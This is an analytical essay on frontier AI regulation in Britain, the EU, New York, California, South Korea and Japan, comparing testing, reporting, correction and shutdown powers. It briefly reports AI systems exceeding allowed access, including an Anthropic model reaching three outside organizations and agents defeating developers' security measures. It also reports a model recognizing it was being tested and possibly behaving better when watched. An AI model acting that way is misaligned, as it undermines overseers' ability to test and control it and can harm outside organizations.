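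On November 29 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

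Some of their evidence came from AISI's own tests. It had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The difference is large over a year:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times at the slower rate, and 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3 times at the faster one.

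The strongest models released since February were improving faster still. If a bill took a year to pass and come into force, models would therefore by then be able to handle hacking tasks at least five times as long as when ministers introduced it. This favors a regulator that can update its own rules, as GovAI proposed.

Compulsory testing may not be enough. In their letter, the directors told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The blog ai-monitor reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognized that it was being tested in 85% of AISI's runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise them. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary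 use. The blog also reported that companies use their strongest models internally for months before any outside tester sees them. A law that gave AISI access just before release would not cover those months.

Burnham responded with four principles, or "guardrails", which he wanted other countries to adopt:

- people should be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly;
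- independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies;
- AI should serve the public good, and developers should keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Byrne welcomed the second and third, which resemble gaps his committee had found. But Burnham announced no law to enforce them. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defenses and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This money will help AISI test the models it receives, but companies can still decline to provide them.

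Burnham hopes to turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. An agreement among Britain, the United States and China would do far more than a British law alone, but it could take a long time to reach and might again be voluntary.

### Would compulsion cost Britain access?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, explained on December 6 why the government preferred this route. He told the BBC it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China, he said, and a British law that led to the loss of those models would be "counterproductive". *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Reynolds applied the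 same argument to compulsory independent testing.

Reynolds is probably right that Britain can't slow frontier AI development by itself. A company that had to stop a training run in London could start it again in Texas. He is also right that losing access to frontier models would hurt Britain. The government's pilot projects used frontier AI to find weaknesses in its systems, and attackers would keep using the best models even if British defenders lost them.

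Testing is a different matter, because it need not slow development anywhere else. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in an extra £400 million a year from British customers, and a law delays its British launch by 30 days. The delay costs the company

£400 million × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ £33 million.

In this invented example, a company that kept its model out of Britain to avoid the test would give up £400 million a year. Leaving would make commercial sense only if the delay were very long or British sales were very small. A company might still refuse the test because it feared that testers would leak its secrets, or that dozens of other countries would demand their own tests. Britain could reduce these risks by strictly protecting the information and accepting tests that trusted foreign institutes had already done.

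Experience in the European Union partly supports Reynolds. American developers still sell their models there under its AI Act, but in 2024 Meta withheld a new image-capable model from the bloc, citing unpredictable regulation. Britain has about 69 million people to the EU's 450 million, so a company would lose less by leaving it out.

Byrne does not appear to have replied to the interview directly, but his committee had already made the opposite case, arguing mainly that Britain can't rely on voluntary access either. No British law prevented September's interruption to AISI's access, which followed a White House request. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Byrne had also said when he opened the inquiry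 that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

The September episode shows that voluntary testing can fail, but it is also the best evidence for Reynolds's argument. Under a compulsory testing law, Anthropic would have faced a British demand to hand over its model and an American request not to. If it had followed the American request, Britain could have fined the company or banned the model from sale, but it could not have made AISI's tests happen. A ban would have caused the loss of access that Reynolds fears. An act could let a minister temporarily waive the test when a foreign government was blocking it. That would weaken the law in the cases that matter most to Washington, but leave it intact when a company refused for its own reasons.

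Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called on developers at the Doha Forum on December 5, the day before the interview, to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she wanted this testing to become an established requirement, like safety assessments in aviation and medicine. Her recommendations also covered open-weight models.

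Metreweli's comparison is a fair challenge to Reynolds, because drug companies accept compulsory approval in Britain and still sell medicines there. But they sometimes apply to larger markets first, so regulation may delay a product's arrival in Britain. A few months' delay matters more for an AI model that finds software flaws than for most drugs. Metreweli's speech supports independent testing, but it is unclear from the reported account whether she wanted Parliament to impose the requirement or thought developers could establish it among themselves.

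Burnham weakened the access argument when he told the Liaison Committee that people at the leading AI companies were worried about the pace of development and had said intervention was needed. Companies that want intervention seem less likely to leave a country because it intervenes, though they may have meant international or voluntary rules. A few days later, King Charles announced voluntary AI principles agreed with Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

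On balance, the risk of losing access is a good reason for Britain not to try to license foreign training runs alone. It is a weaker reason to reject a short, confidential test before a model goes on sale in Britain. It hardly applies to whistleblower protections or a duty to report serious incidents, which would cost developers little and not delay any release.

Business Quarter reported that the government has kept the option of introducing protections before the international talks finish. It may need to legislate even if the talks succeed, because in British law a treaty does not by itself impose duties on companies. If the Manchester Compact required independent testing, Parliament would have to pass an act before AISI or anyone else could compel a developer to take part.

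## Does any Western regulator of this kind already exist?

The European Union's AI Office comes closest. Since August 2026 it has had the power to demand information from developers, test their models, require changes and make a company withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. It can't license models, though, and by early December it had used only its power to demand information. New York has given a state office wide power to write rules for frontier developers, but the law doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. California spreads lighter duties over several agencies, and its governor has recommended far stronger powers, which the legislature has not yet enacted.

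### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original act barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. They also created an office with power to make rules in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

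The main duties apply to large frontier developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. It must also send the office a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

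Developers write these frameworks themselves. The state can penalize a company for breaking its own promises, so a company that promises little faces less risk of a penalty. The new office may be able to change this. Davis Wright Tremaine calls its rulemaking authority broad, while IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes it as authority to adopt rules that implement the act as needed. The word "implement" probably limits the office to rules that carry out duties already in the act. The act requires a framework to explain how the developer manages the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use, so the office could probably demand details of how a company isolates its test computers. A rule that no one may release a model without the office's approval would be much harder to defend in court, because the act contains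 no duty for such a rule to implement.

The act also defines an incident narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 might therefore go unreported unless it met another part of the definition, such as the one on models that deceive their developers. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition for stolen weights or loss of control. New York's office can't easily fix this by regulation, because the definition is in the statute, but it can recommend changes in the annual reports it will send to the governor and legislature starting in January 2028.

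A large developer will not be allowed to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. In practice this is registration rather than licensing, because the act sets no safety test that a company must pass before it files. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the office can ask for more information.

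The payment may matter more than the form. The department will charge large developers the full cost of administering the act. If the office cost $12 million a year and six companies shared it equally, each would pay $2 million. This avoids the main danger of license fees, because the office gets its money whether or not it approves of what a company is doing.

The penalties are light. The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that concealed four incidents would owe at most

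$1 million + 3 × $3 million = $10 million,

which is 0.02% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. The office can also take action of its own, after notice and a hearing, against a developer that doesn't file, doesn't pay or files false information. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too, but the attorney general's fines don't apply to them. The act gives the office no express power to test a model, order a correction or stop a release.

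The office, known as DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), has no track record yet. It has opened registration, and on November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office's power will depend mostly on its first regulations.

### California's three agencies

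California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in 2026. It created no regulator and instead divided duties among existing state offices (Governor of California, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, receives incident reports. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year.

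Legislators had considered delegating more authority. A July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general change the definition of a "large developer" by rule, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Under the final law, most of the duties wouldn't apply to a company with $400 million in revenue, even if it built one of the most dangerous models in the world. The Department of Technology could point out this gap, but the legislature would have to pass a bill to close it. The Office of Emergency Services can accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's, but the act doesn't let any agency write safety standards.

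This choice was deliberate, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, which is meant to avoid both locking in bad rules and simply waiting. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators get better evidence for the next law.

Checking is the weaker part of California's system so far. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, five times as long as in New York. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. More than a year after the law passed, they were still discussing which companies such laws should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The reports are also exempt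 from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the system works. The Office of Emergency Services is due to start publishing anonymized summaries in 2027.

Illinois has a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. By that description, Illinois also leaves much of the choice of safety measures to developers.

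### What California's governor wants to add

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment. One set up a framework for independent verification organizations like those in the FRONTIER Act, and the other created a state registry of AI auditors. Newsom also issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited both apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and cases of AI agents defeating their developers' security measures. The order convened four outside experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws.

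The recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state:

- set baseline safety standards for all AI companies;
- require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting;
- require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting their models down, and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
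- cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

California now has almost no power over a developer's decisions. These standards would give it more than any Western government has now. They would also cover many more companies than SB 53 does. An AI company that sells a scheduling assistant is unlikely to need the same rules as one that trains a model capable of hacking banks.

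Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. This is narrower than a general power to block releases, but someone would still have to decide what counts as an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes the proposal for not specifying what evidence would justify an order. It approves of pairing the order with a tested shutdown procedure, because an order is useless if the company doesn't know how to carry it out.

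The cap on self-improvement is hard to define. Developers already use AI to do much of the work of building new models, and people still direct it. If the cap applied only to systems that work "without human input", a company might avoid it by having an engineer approve each step without really reviewing it. The legislature could prevent this by basing the cap on how much of the research AI does, but officials would then have to measure that.

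California has one advantage over Brussels and London. According to the executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, so an order to halt training would reach the people doing the training, not just the company's local sales.

The recommendations have no legal force, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Newsom's summary assigns the new powers to "the state", so legislators would have to choose between creating a single regulator and dividing the work among agencies again. Congress could also preempt any law they pass.

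### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises general-purpose models directly, while other bodies enforce much of the rest of the EU's AI Act. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the office could engage with companies only informally. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to compel them, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

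WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, lists the office's powers in rising order of severity. If the office suspected that a model could help novices make nerve agents, it would probably start with a voluntary exchange with the developer, which the European Commission calls a technical compliance dialogue. If the answers were poor, it could demand documents, and then access to the model so that it could run tests. If the tests confirmed the danger, it could require stronger safeguards. In a serious case, it could request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

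The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that comes to

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion,

about 500 times the most that New York could collect for a single violation.

The office has no licensing power. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the compute threshold, but it doesn't need permission to train or release it.

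The Commission's rulemaking power is more limited than its enforcement power. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it. The Commission can raise or lower that threshold through a delegated act, the EU's form of delegated rulemaking. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary, by contrast, could only raise the threshold.

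Delegated acts can also change what documents developers must keep, but they can't add new safety duties. The act itself states the safety duties broadly. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others have signed. A company can decline to sign, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the act. This is close to the principles-first approach that Schuett and colleagues recommended, except that the regulator can't use delegated acts to turn the detail into binding rules as practices mature.

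### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An article on the Chinese website Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reported that more than 30 companies received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission has not published the full list. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

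On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By early December, no fine or recall had followed.

The power to demand information has already been useful. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, describes the Office's requests for information about OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and about an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and demanded more, whereas Britain's AISI has no power to make such demands.

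Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents. The Huxiu article traces the difficulty to the act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test. On this reading, a developer could avoid most of its duties for its most powerful model by never putting it on the market.

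The Commission has a reasonable reply. The act requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use, and to notify the Commission before a model is finished. Those duties would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. But this argument works best for models that the company later releases. If a model never leaves the company, the definition is a serious obstacle, and the Commission may need the EU's legislature to change it. New York's act, by contrast, expressly covers internal use.

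### Which powers are missing?

No Western body yet has all the powers that the proposals call for. The EU can intervene against a model on its market but may have little authority over one that a company keeps internal. New York will receive reports on internal models and can write rules, but if a report revealed a serious danger, the state's office would have no express power to make the company fix it.

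| Power | New York's office, from January 2027 | California now | California's recommendations | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and disclosure statements | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | More incident reporting | Information and documents from developers |
| Compel access for testing | None | None | Compulsory testing by independent assessors | Yes |
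| Set binding standards | Rules that implement the act | None | Baseline standards for all AI companies | Compute threshold and documentation, with most safety detail in a voluntary code |
| Order corrections | None | None | Not specified | Yes |
| License | None, but large developers must register | None | None | None, but developers must notify the Commission |
| Stop training or release | None | None | Emergency shutdown and a cap on self-improvement | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the EU market |

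Only the first row has been tested much in practice. The EU has shown that a regulator with legal powers can question more than 30 companies within weeks and reject answers it finds inadequate. No Western regulator has yet shown that it can run its own compulsory tests well, win a court case over an unreleased model, or get a frontier developer to withdraw a product the developer wants to keep selling.

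## How do South Korea and Japan regulate without one?

South Korea and Japan each have a national AI law but no dedicated frontier regulator. Both legislatures passed framework statutes that set out aims and duties and leave most of the detail to the executive. South Korea's science ministry can inspect companies and order them to correct breaches, but the largest fine is about $20,000, and the ministry has suspended fines until at least January 2027. Japan's law has no penalties. The Japanese government writes a plan and guidelines, and companies are supposed to cooperate.

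### What South Korea's act decides

South Korea's National Assembly merged nineteen bills into the AI Basic Act, which passed on December 26, 2024, and took effect on January 22, 2026. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, recounts that the chair of the judiciary committee wanted to pass the bill first and fix any unfinished parts by amendment. The account is well informed but not neutral, because Park is a law professor who sits on the presidential AI council and has campaigned for changes to the act.

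The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists 46 articles, six of which put duties on companies. Most of the others promote the AI industry or set up public bodies, including an AI safety institute. The six articles create four groups of duties, and each group leaves something important for the executive to decide.

| Subject | What the act requires | What it leaves to the executive |
|---|---|---|
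| Transparency | Companies tell users when a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and label what generative AI produces | The form of notices and labels, and some exceptions |
| Safety of the largest models | Developers identify, assess and reduce risks, monitor for accidents and send the results to the ministry | The compute threshold, the methods, and how to submit results |
| High-impact AI | Companies keep a risk plan, explain results, provide human oversight and keep records | Further areas of use, and the details of each measure |
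| Foreign companies | Larger ones appoint a representative in South Korea | How large a company has to be |

"High-impact" AI, a separate category from frontier AI, means a system that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in one of ten areas, such as drinking water, medical devices and hiring. A decree can add areas, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). A cheap program that ranks job applicants could therefore be high-impact, while a frontier model might not be until somebody used it in one of those areas. A model that met both definitions would be subject to both sets of duties.

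The act also applies to systems outside the country if they affect Korean users or markets, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. A foreign company needs a local representative if, for example, its annual turnover is at least 1 trillion won (about $670 million) or it averages a million users in South Korea.

### Which models have safety duties

The decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act. A developer owes safety duties only if its system meets that threshold, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses a risk high enough to have broad and significant effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

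Park found no Korean model above the threshold in early 2026, though the research group Epoch AI had estimated 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The safety duties therefore applied to a few American companies but to none of the Korean firms the ministry was trying to promote.

Even the number takes some work to apply. The ministry's guidelines offer several ways of measuring compute, including theoretical estimates and hardware logs, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The choice can decide whether the law applies. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second. At full speed they would do

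20,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 operations,

which is over the line. But chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. If these averaged 40% of full speed, they would do about 6.9 × 10^25 operations, which is under it.

The other two conditions are matters of judgment. The state-of-the-art technology condition would also let a developer argue that its safety duties ended once better models overtook its own, even if its model was no less dangerous than before.

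The ministry's authority to add these conditions is debatable. The only criterion in the act's safety article is the amount of computation, and the article lets a decree set the standard for that. Korean courts can refuse to apply a decree that conflicts with its parent act, so someone could argue that every system above 10^26 operations should be covered. But the companies that benefit from the extra conditions have no reason to bring that case.

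Park also thinks the threshold needs reconsidering because much of a model's ability now comes from the computation it uses while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. The ministry could change the threshold with a new decree, without going back to the Assembly.

### How the ministry reshaped the act

The decree, which the cabinet approves, ranks below the act, followed by the ministry's formal notices and then its guidelines. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but companies rely on them to learn what the ministry expects. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that the statute gives little detail about which companies in the supply chain owe which duties. The ministry therefore had much freedom, which it used mostly to narrow the law.

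Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses it to choose whom to interview. Under the EU's AI Act, both companies have duties that protect the applicants. The Korean act puts its duties on "AI business operators", and Park writes that people had expected one category of operator to include the employer. The ministry's guidelines instead treat the employer as a "user" whom the developer has to protect, though the employer could have protected itself in its contract with the developer. The applicant gets little firm legal protection beyond a provision that companies should make an effort to assess effects on basic rights.

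The ministry made this choice because it worried about burdening every industry that uses AI. It also narrowed the definition of high-impact AI, mostly to systems that make decisions without human involvement. The ministry says few uses other than highly automated self-driving cars now qualify.

In South Korea, the executive used its discretion to narrow a law within about a year of its passage. The same could happen in the United States if Congress gave an agency broad authority and a president who disliked the statute appointed its head. A legislature can guard against this by specifying in the act whom it protects and which companies it covers. Debates about broad rulemaking usually concern the opposite risk, that an agency might take too much power.

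The ministry changed much less for frontier models. Park says that because so few developers were affected, the ministry's safety guidelines still impose the rigorous requirements the drafters intended. Park also finds the requirements broad and ambiguous, which would be a problem if the ministry tried to enforce them.

### Inspections, orders and fines

South Korea's science minister can inspect companies and order them to suspend or correct violations, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. New York's new office will lack the power to issue such orders.

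The ministry added the investigation power to the bill in a single day, at a subcommittee meeting in November 2024 (Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*). Companies objected. The government then said it would write exceptions into the decree, and the companies complained that the criteria for the exceptions were unclear (Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*).

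The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three breaches that can lead to it: failing to notify users, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. Neglecting the safety duties is not among them, so the ministry would have to investigate, find a violation and issue an order before it could fine the developer for disobeying.

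Companies' legal duties took effect in January 2026, but the ministry is allowing a grace period of at least a year, during which it won't impose fines and will investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. It rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025).

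In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a Stimson Center paper, Lee (2026) says the government might extend the grace period past January 2027. Lee would prefer to phase in enforcement with larger penalties. The case for some leniency is that the ministry finished its rules late. In a December 2025 survey, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they weren't ready to comply. But that is a poor reason to spare the developers of frontier models, which are large foreign companies that already deal with similar laws elsewhere.

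### Changes during 2026

The Assembly passed an amendment to the act on December 30, 2025, before the act took effect. Some parts of the amendment came into force with the act in January. The rest followed on July 21, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). These later provisions required changes to the decree, which the government published in draft on May 21 and approved on July 14.

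The revised decree deals with promoting AI. According to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), it covers preferences for AI products in public purchasing, support for groups that have trouble using AI, money for start-ups, and new research institutes. Shin & Kim mention jobseekers, farmers, and employees of small companies outside the capital region among the groups the draft would help. None of this would change what a frontier developer has to do about a dangerous model.

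More substantial changes may follow. In its action plan, the presidential council told the ministry to amend the act to protect people affected by AI, such as job applicants, and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and the businesses that use their products. The ministry has set up a task force and a forum where companies, academics and civil society groups can propose changes. In August the government also published a set of AI ethics principles describing shared values for people who develop and use AI.

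### Japan's plan and guidelines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September 1. An outline from the Cabinet Office gives two reasons for the law: Japan was lagging in developing and using AI, and many citizens were worried about the technology. The government would rely on existing laws to deal with much of the harm from AI.

Japan's 28-article *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (official translation, Japanese Law Translation, 2025) creates an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters under the cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, and all the other ministers are members. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for AI, which takes effect when the cabinet approves it. The cabinet can change the plan in the same way, without a vote in the Diet. It adopted the first plan in December 2025. According to the OECD, the plan's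 principles include promoting innovation while mitigating risks and adapting quickly to change.

Three articles matter most for a company with a dangerous model.

- Article 7 says that businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures. Citizens need only endeavor to.
- Article 13 tells the government to write guidelines for the appropriate development and use of AI, in line with international norms.
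- Article 16 tells the government to study AI, including cases in which its misuse has harmed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice based on what it learns.

Japan's act sets no penalties and doesn't let the government order a company to do anything. It allows the cabinet to issue binding orders, but only about the headquarters' own affairs. Japan therefore fits the principles-plus-decree model less closely than South Korea does, because its executive fills in the detail with documents that companies can decline to follow.

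The government has little power to enforce the duty to cooperate. If it asked a developer for test results, it could argue that Article 7 required the developer to answer, but it could not penalize a refusal under the act. Japan's general law on administrative procedure also forbids officials to treat a company badly because it declined to follow their guidance.

Cooperation may work well with companies that want government contracts or good relations with ministries, but it is less promising with a foreign developer that has few staff in Japan. The act doesn't mention foreign companies, though Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that discussions in the Diet indicated it should apply to them. If cooperation failed, the government would need a new statute. The act partly provides for this by directing the government to review the law's operation and take any necessary measures,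 but it sets no date for the review.

### Who fills in the detail, and how fast

The Korean act lets the executive change the compute threshold by decree as it sees fit. It could, for example, lower the threshold to 10^25 operations or raise it to 10^27. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill, only Congress could lower the American threshold, so South Korea could bring a smaller but dangerous model under its law much sooner.

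The act is stricter about what kind of duty the ministry can impose. It requires developers to assess and reduce risks, so the ministry can specify how they do that. It doesn't require them to get permission for anything, so a decree requiring a license for frontier models would probably be invalid. New York's new office is in a similar position, since it can make rules that implement the RAISE Act.

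Japan's cabinet has more freedom to choose what its guidelines cover because they are not binding. It could publish guidelines on model weights, self-improving systems or almost any other AI subject, as long as they reflected international norms.

South Korea's record on speed is mixed. The government revised the decree in 54 days in 2026, well under the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act would allow for its main rules. But the revision mostly granted benefits, which attract less opposition than duties. The original decree took much longer. The ministry had planned to publish a draft by June 2025 but released the first one on September 8. It opened the formal 40-day comment period in November and finished the decree only in time for the act to take effect, nearly 13 months after the Assembly had passed the act.

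### One dangerous model under six sets of rules

A hypothetical case shows how the systems differ. An American company spends $5 billion a year on AI and has annual revenue of $3 billion. It has trained a general-purpose model using 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it worldwide in a month. The company's tests then show that the model can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software without human help. The model has not attacked anything outside the tests, deceived its testers or escaped their control.

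The table shows each proposed law as if it had passed and its start-up period were over. It shows Britain, South Korea and Japan as they stood in December 2026. A question mark means the text leaves that point undecided.

| System | Who must the company tell? | Who judges the risk? | Who can delay the release? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 licensing framework | The oversight body, when it registers; whether it must report this test result (?) | The oversight body, by no stated standard (?) | The oversight body, if the license covers release (?) | Damages in court; no fines stated (?) |
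| FRONTIER Act, July version | No one immediately; the public, by the day of release | The company, then a private verifier; the commerce secretary in an emergency | The commerce secretary, if the risk counts as "imminent" (?) | Up to $1 million a day per violation; up to $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order |
| Britain now | No one | The company, and AISI if the company allows it | Only the company | Nothing |
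| Commons committee's regulator | The regulator, before release | The regulator, by a threshold still to be set (?) | The regulator | Penalties still to be set (?) |
| South Korea | The science ministry; the act sets no deadline (?) | The company, then the ministry | The ministry, if it finds a violation and its order can cover release (?) | Up to 30 million won for disobeying an order, after the grace period |
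| Japan | No one, unless the duty to cooperate covers a request for the results (?) | The company; officials can study the risk and advise | Only the company | Nothing under the act |

Under the 2023 framework, the company would almost certainly need a license. The senators gave GPT-4 as their example, and outside estimates put this model's training compute at about 15 times GPT-4's. The company would have to maintain a testing program and report harmful incidents, but the test has harmed nobody, so the oversight body might learn of the result only through an audit. It could then try to withhold the license, and the company could respond that its testing program had worked as intended.

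The FRONTIER Act would put the company in its highest tier. Over three years the company would have spent $15 billion (3 × $5 billion) and taken in $9 billion (3 × $3 billion), which is above both limits. The test result doesn't fit any of the four kinds of incident that a company must report within 72 hours. The first outsider to see it would probably be the independent verification organization, which would have access to the company's staff and records.

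Much would then depend on how the verifier interpreted the word "imminent". Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary of the bill that an imminent catastrophic risk triggers both emergency orders and a mandatory referral involving the verifier. A strict verifier might decide that a model able to attack hospitals by itself met the definition. A lenient one might answer that the model was still locked inside the company, and that its ability to find flaws would also help defenders, which the bill lets the verifier count as a benefit. The commerce secretary could still act without a referral if someone in the government knew about the danger before the release.

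An emergency order would be hard to ignore. The company takes in

$3 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $8.2 million a day

from its entire business, which is less than the maximum fine of $10 million a day. The secretary could also restrict the model instead of suspending it, for example by letting only vetted security firms use it while they repaired the flaws it had found. The November revision of the bill would give officials another option, since they could order corrections without showing that a catastrophe was imminent.

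In Britain, the company could choose whether to send the model to AISI and follow its advice. Sector regulators would have nothing to examine until a bank or hospital adopted the model.

The Commons committee's regulator would have the clearest authority to hold the model back, because the committee wants it to have a say over release and to receive safety evidence beforehand. Parliament would still have to decide how much hacking ability is too much and what the penalty should be for ignoring the regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group in London, proposed a similar body in July. Its regulator could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when it identified harms, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

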